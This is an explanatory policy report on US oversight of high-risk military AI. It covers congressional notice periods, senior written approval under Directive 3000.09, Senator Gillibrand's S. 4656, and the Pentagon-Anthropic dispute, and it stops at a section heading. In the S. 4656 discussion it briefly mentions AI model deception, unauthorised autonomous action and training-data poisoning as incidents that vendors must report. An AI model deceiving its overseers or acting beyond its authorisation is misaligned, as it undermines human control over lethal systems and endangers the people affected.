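# Advance notice to Congress and written approval by senior officials as controls on high-consequence military AI

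## How notification periods and written approval work

The United States military uses artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, suggest targets, probe computer networks and guide weapons. Some members of Congress want tighter control over the riskiest of these uses and have turned to two tools much older than the technology. A *notification period* is the time set by law, before or after an act, within which the executive branch must inform named committees of Congress. *Written approval* is a signed decision by an executive branch official of at least a stated rank, required before an activity may begin. This requirement moves the decision to a more senior level.

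In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which would use both notification periods and written approval to control military AI. The bill is not law, but its text illustrates how such rules fit together.

### Three missions and two kinds of machine

Nuclear weapons are the gravest case. Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, links and procedures through which a president learns of an attack and sends orders to the forces. AI could help read warning data or keep the links working. In principle it could also pick targets or carry out a launch, where a mistake would be irreversible.

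In cyber operations, the important distinction is whether the effects stay inside the military's own networks. Software that hunts for intruders inside those networks is routine defense. An operation that is meant or likely to have effects outside them can disable someone else's system and may spread beyond the intended target. An AI system can look for a weakness, write the code to exploit it and choose the next step faster than a person can follow.

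Lethal targeting runs from gathering intelligence to identifying a target, deciding to attack, and carrying out the attack. Militaries often use AI well before the decision to attack, to merge streams of intelligence or recommend targets. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, accepted that AI could identify potential targets but said that humans must be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend.

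Much of the law depends on the distinction between three kinds of system used in targeting. An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A person may be watching and able to stop the attack, but the weapon can proceed without their approval. A *semi-autonomous weapon*, as S. 4656 defines it, engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if its software found and ranked the candidates. A homing missile that guides itself to a ship the operator chose is semi-autonomous. A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data or recommends targets or plans to a human who decides. It does not fire weapons.

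The same image-recognition model can be used in an autonomous weapon or for decision support. It is part of an autonomous weapon if engineers install it in a drone that attacks whatever the model classifies as a tank, and it is decision support if it draws a box around the tank on an analyst's screen. The law can treat these uses very differently even though the technical difference is small. A rule about autonomy in weapons, such as the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, depends on whether a person or the system selects the target, so it may do little to govern a recommendation that a hurried officer accepts without checking.

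### The parts of a notification duty

According to the Congressional Research Service guide *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), reporting laws typically specify who must report, by when, to whom, and with what information. A duty tied to particular acts also needs a trigger and usually has exceptions. Drafters often have fewer options for dealing with a breach.

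How often Congress must be notified depends on what triggers the requirement. Under S. 4656, the trigger is the "initial operational deployment" of a category of high-consequence AI application, so the Secretary of Defense would have to notify Congress before the first real mission but not before later ones.

*Advance notice* must reach Congress before the act, while *after-the-fact notice* is due within a set time afterwards. The bill normally requires notice 15 days before deployment. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could instead notify Congress within 48 hours after deployment and state the reasons. This exception can delay notice by up to 17 days and, more importantly, let deployment happen before Congress hears of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can count calendar days or only days in session. The choice matters because 15 calendar days in an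 August recess may pass without a vote.

Who receives a notice can matter as much as when it is due. The bill's text sends the 15-day notices only to the armed services committees, which write defence policy but do not appropriate the money. Defense One (2026) instead reported that the notices would go to the congressional defense committees, a group that also includes the defence appropriators. The notices would include a description of the application and its mission, a summary of the tests, the safeguards and limitations, and the identity of the accountable humans. Without these details, a committee would have little basis for objecting.

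Enforcement is weak, and S. 4656 contains no penalty for a late or missing notice. Congress can authorise one of its chambers or agencies to sue, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the plaintiff must still show a concrete injury that a court can remedy, and other legal doctrines may block the case. A political sanction is more likely, imposed by an angry committee with a say over next year's budget.

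People often speak of "going to Congress" as if it were one thing. It covers at least four duties of very different strength.

| Duty | What the executive must do | Can Congress stop the act by withholding agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Send the facts, before or after the act | No |
| Consult | Hear members' views before deciding | No |
| Certify | Sign a statement that stated conditions hold | No, though an official who cannot truthfully sign may not lawfully proceed |
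| Obtain consent | Request permission and wait for Congress to grant it by law | Yes |

### Why notice alone does not bind

The "legislative veto" once let Congress block executive decisions rather than only be informed of them. By the early 1980s, hundreds of statutes allowed one chamber, both chambers or even a single committee to cancel an executive decision by vote, without the President's involvement.

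The U.S. Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in 1983 in the case of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had come to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives reversed the suspension by passing a resolution that members had no printed copy of when they voted. The Court held that the House was making law because it had changed the legal rights of people outside the legislative branch, and that lawmaking requires passage by both chambers and presentation to the President. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Congress now had to choose between writing impossibly specific laws and surrendering its lawmaking function to the executive.

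Notice requirements survived the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha*. In a footnote, the majority recalled the Court's earlier approval of "report and wait" laws, under which an agency reports a planned action and then waits for a fixed period before taking it. The wait gives Congress time to pass a law against the action, as it did in 1973 when it stayed the proposed Federal Rules of Evidence, which it later revised. A committee's objection, however strong, does not legally block the action. If Congress passes no law, the executive may go ahead when the period ends.

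A short notice period makes it unlikely that Congress can enact an objection in time. The Constitution gives the President ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, or at least 11 calendar days. If he used them all, Congress would have to pass its objection within about four days of receiving a 15-day notice to get his answer before the deployment. Some statutes allow more time. A 2017 law on Russia sanctions sets a default period of 30 days and extends it automatically if Congress passes a disapproval, and again if the President vetoes it. The Congressional Research Service regards the constitutionality of such extensions as unsettled, because Congress makes the executive wait longer without the President's signature.

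### Counting the votes

A *joint resolution of disapproval* is a measure passed by both chambers to stop an act. The President can veto it, and usually has good reason to, since the act is his own administration's. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber: 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, if every member votes. So 34 senators are enough to preserve the President's decision, even if the entire House and the other 66 senators oppose it.

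One party seldom wins the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override a veto. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's monthly *Defense Readout* (2026), by 12 November they had at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 Senate seats. On those counts, they would still need the votes of 35 other representatives and 12 other senators for an override.

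A *joint resolution of approval* reverses the burden, because the act may not go ahead until both chambers pass the resolution and the President signs it. His veto hardly matters, since he wants the resolution to pass. A majority against it in either chamber stops the act, and so does the failure to hold a vote. Choosing between the two procedures means deciding what happens when Congress does nothing, which is the easiest thing for it to do.

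According to the Congressional Research Service, disapproval can succeed when a new President dislikes what his predecessor did, when the act comes from a body outside the President's control, when the President declines to veto for political reasons, or when opposition is overwhelming. Only the last two are likely to help against a military deployment that the sitting President wants.

Requiring congressional approval has its own drawbacks. A 1948 law required both chambers to approve each suspended deportation. Within a year, the House Judiciary Committee, facing thousands of cases annually, called the arrangement "not workable". Congress can plausibly approve a few weighty decisions, but not a stream of routine ones. Approval is also slow in an emergency, and a proposal that most members support can fail because they never vote on it.

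Critics of approval requirements also object on constitutional grounds that one chamber, by refusing assent, would be exercising the veto that *Chadha* abolished. The objection is weaker if Congress first withdraws an authority and then considers requests to restore it, since the executive is then only making a proposal. S. 4656 has roughly this structure. It bans autonomous weapons outside its exceptions, but Congress can permit them by joint resolution.

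### What notice can do without a veto

Even a non-binding notice has some value. An official who must describe a system to Congress has to find out what it does, which tests it passed and who will be accountable for it. Staff who know the notice is coming have a reason to finish the legal review beforehand. If the system later fails, investigators can use the notice to compare what happened with what the department told the committees, and senior officials cannot easily claim ignorance.

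Advance notice gives members of Congress time before a deployment to ask questions, demand a briefing, object privately or, if the material is unclassified, go public. The executive branch may change its plan to avoid a dispute. Notice after the fact provides a record but doesn't give members that time, though it can still influence the next deployment.

Committees' questions carry weight because agencies depend on Congress for money. Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes between *Chadha* and the end of 2013, by one count cited by the Congressional Research Service, even though courts probably wouldn't enforce them. Agencies may comply anyway, because many of these provisions require a committee's approval before an agency spends or moves funds, and an agency that defies the committee this year must ask it for money the next. Notice gives the committee the information it needs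 to use that leverage, provided the right committee receives it.

### Approving a system and approving an operation

Written approval does not require a vote in Congress. A complete rule specifies the lowest rank that may sign, the activity that must wait for the signature, what the signer must first establish, and how long the approval lasts. It also specifies who may grant a *waiver*, a decision by a named official to set the requirement aside in a particular case. S. 4656 would set the lowest rank at under secretary of defense or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

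The signer works for the President, who can overrule or dismiss him, so the rule restrains subordinates far more than it restrains the White House. It can still affect what the White House hears. In *Congressional Administration of Foreign Affairs*, the law professor Rebecca Ingber accepts that presidents usually win disputes over foreign policy but denies that their final position is settled in advance. According to a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell, she argues that Congress can influence that position by changing who takes part in a decision and how much power they have. On this view, a required signature matters because it gives one more official the standing to refuse, or at least to delay and ask why.

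How much written approval matters depends on what the official is signing. An official approves a system once, or once per version, using test results, known failures and legal review to decide, for example, whether a targeting program is reliable enough for a certain kind of mission. Operations need a new approval each time. The official decides whether a particular attack on a particular target should go ahead that day, based on intelligence about the target and the people nearby.

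Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets in a month. Under system approval, an under secretary signs one document before the month begins, and officers in the field handle every recommendation. Under operation approval, someone with the required rank must consider each proposed strike, up to 1,000 times. System approval takes little time during combat, but the under secretary doesn't review individual targets and so can't catch a recommendation to strike a school. An official who reviews each strike can catch that mistake with enough time and information, but both become scarcer as the number of recommendations rises.

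The two approvals also become outdated in different ways. Intelligence about a target may be out of date within hours. A system approval can stay in force for years while engineers change the software or commanders take the system to a different battlefield, until the approval no longer describes the system in use. Setting an expiry date or requiring new approval after a substantial change reduces that risk, though someone has to decide which changes are substantial.

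## The rules in force for US military AI

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the main rule requiring senior officials to approve military AI, though it covers only weapons. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

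The directive bans no type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision to reporters, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive's basic requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each shot to meet that standard. An officer who decides when, where and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgement even if the weapon then finds its own targets. The US government argued in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and kinds of warfare.

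Because this standard is so loose, its effect depends heavily on who applies it. For certain autonomous weapons, the directive has a few of the department's top officials apply it, in a process called *senior review*.

### Which weapons need senior review

Senior review applies to autonomous weapon systems, including those that an operator supervises and those that also have a semi-autonomous mode.

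Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how precisely the operator has chosen the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator chooses one vehicle or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A missile fired at one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous even if it picks which vehicle to hit. Choosing only a model of tank is not specific enough, so the same missile is operating as an autonomous weapon if the operator sends it to search a valley for any tank of that model.

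The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only materiel (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
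- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer might against a drone.

A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship while a sailor supervises it fits the second exemption. The exemption would not cover the same gun if the navy meant it to select and fire on people approaching a pier. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

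The directive does not cover some technology, including unarmed platforms, mines and all "cyberspace capabilities". It therefore does not require senior review of a program that breaks into foreign networks, even if the program chooses its own next steps. Congress adopted a separate AI policy for nuclear weapons in the FY2025 NDAA, the annual defence authorization act.

The officials must review and approve a modified version of a weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved before. In principle, this keeps approvals matched to the software in use. But the directive does not define a substantial difference, and an engineer who retrains a model every month will often have to judge whether the new version needs approval.

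The armed service or agency that builds the weapon first decides whether it needs review. Department guidance is supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. A working group of policy, engineering, testing, legal and military staff can advise, but only when the service or agency asks. A service that wrongly classifies its own weapon as exempt could field it without review by the senior officials.

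### What the officials must verify

Three officials must each approve a weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking military officer. The weapon needs three approvals again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

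Formal development of a major programme begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Researchers can build and test early prototypes before then without senior approval. "Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use, however the department bought it. A prototype counts as fielded once a unit takes it on a real mission, but not when it is used in an exercise.

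The first review looks mostly at designs and plans, and the second asks for evidence that they worked.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or stop or ask the operator; the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
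| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and cyber protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, environment and use |
| Correction | Plans exist for realistic testing | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Deployment and use will follow them |
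| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

These are serious questions, but the directive does not set a standard that a weapon must meet on them. It does not specify, for example, how often a weapon may mistake a bus for a military truck. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the reviewers decide what is acceptable. They have no deadline for deciding, and approvals do not expire, so a weapon that never changes substantially does not need a second review.

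### Waivers for urgent need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may request the waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

A waiver removes the requirement for senior approval, but in principle the service must still meet its separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality before sending it to the front. Senior officials no longer check that the service has done this properly. One official signs instead of three, and that person may have little more to go on than the service's account of the urgency.

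There is little public evidence of how often these procedures are used. The Congressional Research Service primer, updated in March 2026, does not give the number of systems that officials have reviewed, approved, rejected or exempted by waiver. It also says that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether senior review is demanding or whether hardly any weapon has had to undergo it. A published count of approvals would not settle this without a count of the weapons that the services had classified as exempt.

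### What Congress learns, and when

Congress has added three duties to report on how the department uses and changes its own policy, but it has not written senior review into law.

| Law | What Congress receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 NDAA, section 251 | A description of any change to Directive 3000.09 and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| FY2025 NDAA, section 1066 | A comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 31 December 2029 |
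| FY2026 NDAA, section 1061 | The rationale for a waiver, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's expected duration | Within 30 days after the waiver |

The duty to report waivers is now permanent law, at 10 U.S.C. 130g. The text in PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* requires an unclassified notice to the congressional defense committees and lets the Secretary of Defense add a classified annex. An unclassified rationale would at least let members argue about a waiver in public, though the annex could hold the most important details.

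All three provide notice only after the fact. If the Deputy Secretary signs a waiver on 1 March, the weapon could go into combat on 2 March, but the notice would not be due until 31 March. None of these laws requires a separate notice when officials approve a weapon in the normal way, so Congress may have to wait for the next annual report. It could therefore learn sooner about a weapon that skipped review than about one that passed. This makes some sense, since the weapon that skipped review probably deserves more suspicion, but members have no guaranteed chance to object before either weapon is first used.

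Section 130g also doesn't require the Secretary to report a weapon that a service has decided is semi-autonomous or purely defensive, because such a weapon needs no waiver. A committee that wanted to check those classifications would have to ask for the records.

None of the three laws makes the department wait before it acts, as S. 4656, Senator Gillibrand's bill, normally would.

### Software that recommends targets

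Under the directive's text, senior review does not cover decision-support systems that recommend targets. These systems can fall outside review in two ways, depending on how engineers package the software.

Stand-alone software is outside the directive, which does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". This would normally exclude a program that ranks buildings on a screen for an officer to consider. If engineers build the same program into a weapon, the directive applies, but the weapon can still be semi-autonomous and so exempt from senior review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes software that identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator and prioritizes selected targets, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select a target.

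The directive does set some requirements for software of this kind. Semi-autonomous weapons must still go through realistic testing and legal review, and trained operators must be able to understand their controls. The Congressional Research Service primer describes senior review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts from that review any weapon that has only semi-autonomous modes.

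The problem with the condition about operator control is that the directive sets no minimum time for considering a recommendation and does not require the operator to see the intelligence behind it. An officer who has ten seconds per target and accepts every recommendation still formally controls the decision, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the department should treat the AI "kill chain" (the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike) as a weapon system in its own right. This change would bring more software under the directive's rules on testing and legal review, but not necessarily under senior review, because a program that only recommends targets would still qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. To close the gap, the department would also have to narrow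 the exemption, perhaps by requiring senior review when software proposes targets for lethal attacks faster than people can realistically check them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions to replacing them.

Software outside the directive is subject mostly to guidance. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 ongoing AI projects. The 10 included tools to identify targets and improve tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the project officials had taken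 at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the 10 told the GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had authority to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought further hiring unlikely. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. For many targeting tools, developers have advice on how to build them but few people to help apply it, and the directive does not require a senior official's signature.

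Britain's Ministry of Defence has a broader policy. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It applies to a program that recommends targets because the program uses AI, whereas under the American directive the program's treatment depends first on whether it is a weapon and then on who selects the target. Designated Responsible AI Senior Officers within British defence organisations oversee compliance with JSP 936.

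The distinction may soon matter more in the United States. In April 2026 the military approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's forecast of systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A weapon that worked this way could count as autonomous under the directive, in which case it would need senior review unless exempt. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets today.

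### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

Until 2026, the companies that supplied AI models to the military could add their own limits through contracts and usage policies. In January of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their products. A memo that month also included a promise to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ.

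The instruction led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), news reports linked Claude to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the department was using the model. Officials worried that the company might try to restrict them, and asked it to allow the model's use for "all lawful purposes".

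Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused to permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but objected that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defence contractors from working with it and phase out its products within six months.

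Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction in a California district court on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington denied the company's request to suspend the measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, this undid the injunction. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) on 1 October.

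The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was partly about a future use. The dispute still affects how much the US must rely on the government's own controls. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and a vendor that accepts any lawful use gives up its contractual basis for refusing to support them. A company answers to its owners and can reverse its decision, so its refusal was never a substitute for public oversight. But without that refusal, senior review is one of the few remaining points at which someone outside the programme can refuse.

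### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains the order and applies to AI across the military and intelligence agencies.

The memorandum does not mention senior review, and its general principles could support keeping it or cutting it. An official who considers three signatures an unnecessary barrier could cite the memorandum's call for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But the memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, and the new directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. These provisions could justify retaining approval by senior officials, perhaps by fewer of them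 or only for a narrower set of weapons.

Other parts of the memorandum turn the government's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may set up a process to grant exceptions of up to a year. They must report each exception in writing within 30 days to two of the President's advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

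Decision-support software might come under some new rules. The memorandum orders a separate policy for governing AI in national security systems, again within 90 days, and a classified annex. It also rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, on the same subject, and its accompanying guidance. How much control the replacement provides will depend on documents that may be partly secret.

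No reissued Directive 3000.09 has turned up in public sources through early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is unknown whether a rewrite would keep senior review. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan wrote about it. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publicising it. If it did finish, section 251 would require it to notify the defence committees within 30 days, so members of Congress could know more than the public does.

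The department's other decisions suggest a strong interest in speed. In November Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for its initial operations (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its planners want Congress to grant it powers like those of an armed service, but note that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation.

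The current directive would bind such a command because it applies throughout the department. But its list of bodies that must submit weapons for senior review includes only the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. If the new command is to develop its own weapons, a revised directive should name it, or officials could argue over who has to ask for approval.

Congress has only partly protected itself against a weaker directive. Section 130g covers waivers under "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot end the reporting duty by renaming or renumbering the policy. But if a new version abolished senior review, the notices would stop because there would be no review to waive. Congress would learn of the change under section 251, up to 30 days after it took effect. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence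 Defense Act of 2026*, which would put review requirements into statute so that the department could not remove them by issuing a new directive.

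## What the bills of 2026 would require

Four Senate bills of 2026 would write controls on military AI into statute. Democrats sponsor all four, and none is law. The House has its own bill on the subject, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Of the four Senate bills, Senator Gillibrand's S. 4656 relies most heavily on notice to Congress. It is the only one that would generally require the department to report a new kind of high-risk AI before using it on a mission.

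### The uses that S. 4656 covers

Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Defense would have to set up a process for designating categories of AI as high-consequence. The bill itself puts five categories on the list:

- selecting targets for a nuclear weapon, or launching or detonating one;
- supporting decisions about lethal targeting, including by merging intelligence or recommending targets;
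- supporting cyber operations that are meant or reasonably likely to have effects outside the department's own systems;
- autonomous weapons, including those that an operator supervises;
- analysing data about Americans inside the United States, for example to track them or score them as threats.

The Secretary could add any other category that carries a material risk of death, unlawful force, major mission failure or similar harm.

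S. 4656 would require a senior official's signature for targeting software and cyber operations, the main additions to current policy. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review of a stand-alone program that recommends targets, or of any cyberspace capability.

The bill's definitions list more uses than its five mandatory categories, adding time-sensitive decision support, mission-critical logistics and "any use relating to" nuclear command, control and communications. But the definition covers only uses that the Secretary designates. An AI model that reads missile-warning data is therefore on the longer list but outside the five mandatory categories. The department could argue that the model needs no approval until the Secretary designates it, while the sponsor could reply that the definition already includes it. Congress could resolve this dispute by using the same list in both places.

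### One signature and eight preconditions

A high-consequence application could not go into operational use until a senior official determined in writing that it met the bill's requirements. The Secretary would choose the official, who would have to rank at least as high as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

Before signing, the official must ensure that the department has completed eight tasks. It must have tested the system realistically, reviewed it against law and policy, and documented its intended missions, its limitations and how it could fail. It must have given operators procedures for overriding the system or switching it off, a fallback in case it fails, and suitable training and doctrine. It must also have set up logs that investigators can use and arranged for someone to monitor the system after deployment.

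The official confirms that the department did this work, not that the system performed well. Testing must be "sufficient to assess performance", but the bill sets no minimum standard. A program that wrongly flagged one building in ten could qualify if the testers had measured and recorded that error rate, though an under secretary who saw the figure could still refuse to sign. The department must complete the eight tasks only "as appropriate to the application", so the official has some room to decide that one of them does not apply.

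Approval under S. 4656 would be weaker in some ways than senior review under the directive. One official would sign instead of three, and only before deployment, whereas the directive also requires approval before formal development. Autonomous weapons would have to go through both procedures as long as the directive remained in force, because S. 4656 does not replace it.

In an emergency, though, the bill is stricter than the directive. The directive lets the Deputy Secretary waive senior review, but S. 4656 contains no waiver of written approval, and its urgent exception applies only to the notice to Congress. If a commander needs a new targeting program tonight, Congress can be notified later, but an under secretary must still approve the program in writing before the first mission.

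The bill does not make clear whether one approval can cover more than one system. It defines an application as a "use" of AI, so a department lawyer could argue that a single approval for recommending targets covers every program that recommends targets. The preconditions suggest that each system needs its own approval, since failure modes and test results are specific to a system. The approval does not expire, and section 3 does not require a new one when engineers retrain the model.

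S. 4656 would also require a clearly identified human decision-maker, or chain of decision-makers, for each approved application. These people must be able in practice to pause or override the system. They must also have the information needed to understand its significant recommendations, "to the extent technically feasible". This information requirement goes beyond the directive, which does not require an operator to see the intelligence behind a recommendation. But the bill sets no minimum time for reviewing the information, and the feasibility qualification is lenient for large AI models, whose reasoning even their developers often can't reconstruct.

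### Notice for the first deployment in a category

Written approval applies to an individual application, but the 15-day notice to Congress applies only to the "initial operational deployment of a category". Once a program that recommends targets was in use, a second program from another company, with different training data and different failures, would need written approval but apparently no notice.

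The wording could even exempt the first program approved under the new law, because the bill has no rule for categories that the military was using before enactment. The Government Accountability Office's October review showed that the Pentagon already has projects for tools that identify targets. If any such tool had supported a real mission before the bill became law, the Pentagon could argue that the category's initial deployment had already happened and that it didn't have to notify Congress. Congress probably wouldn't accept that reading, but the text doesn't rule it out. Requiring a notice for each system, and for each substantial change to a system, would close both gaps but create more paperwork.

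The bill is stricter about what counts as deployment. It excludes testing, training and experimentation only if they take place "in a controlled environment". A headquarters that tried out a new program while planning real strikes would therefore be deploying it, even if the headquarters called it an experiment.

The exception for urgent cases depends on the Secretary's judgement, because the bill does not define "extraordinary circumstances" or let a committee reject the claim. The bill also does not require an unclassified version of any notice, so a committee could receive a full account of a targeting program on time and be unable to discuss it in public.

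After the first deployment, the department would brief the armed services committees each year on how it was implementing these rules, and the committees would also hear about some failures. S. 4656 would require companies that supply the department with designated frontier models (its term for large AI models of particular importance to national security) to report security incidents and dangerous behaviour. Companies would have 72 hours after discovery to report the theft of a model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) or the poisoning of its training data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action.

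The Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. Congress might therefore not hear of a theft until 10 days after the company discovered it, or of dangerous behaviour until 14 days after. These reports would cover later systems in a category as well as the first, but only once something had gone wrong. The clause also needs correcting, because it starts the Secretary's seven days from a report under subsection (b), which deals with guidance to contractors, but the reports come under subsection (c).

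### Certifying autonomous weapons

Section 6 of S. 4656 bans the department from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with exceptions that largely match the directive's exemptions from senior review. The bill adds an exception for systems that intercept surface-to-air missiles.

The bill leaves out the directive's exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. If the navy wanted an uncrewed boat to shoot down attacking drones by itself while a sailor supervised from shore, the directive would not require senior review, but the bill would require a vote of Congress.

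At least 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon, the Secretary would still have to certify to the congressional defense committees that it fits an exception and meets six conditions, including legal review, realistic testing and limits on where and when it may operate. Unlike the 15-day notices, these certifications would go to the defense appropriators as well as the armed services committees. They would apply to each "system" rather than to a category, so a second weapon of the same kind would need its own.

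The duty to certify is much broader than it first appears because the list of exceptions also includes semi-autonomous weapons. These include homing missiles, so on a literal reading of the bill, the Secretary would have to certify every new guided missile 30 days before fielding it, and certify missiles already in the arsenal before forces could use them. The bill does not waive the 30-day period in urgent cases.

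The rule would also be unworkable as written. An excepted system "may be developed" only if the Secretary certifies that it has completed operational testing, but engineers cannot finish testing a weapon before they are allowed to develop it. To fix this, Congress would have to separate the conditions for development from those for fielding, as the directive already does.

The nuclear provisions conflict in a different way. Section 3 would require written approval and notice for AI that selects nuclear targets or executes a launch, but section 6 would ban those uses without exception, so an under secretary's approval could not make them lawful. The nuclear entry in section 3 would matter only if Congress later removed or narrowed the ban. Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance also appear in both sections, but section 6 would allow some of those uses, and the approval requirement would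 apply to them.

### Asking Congress to permit the rest

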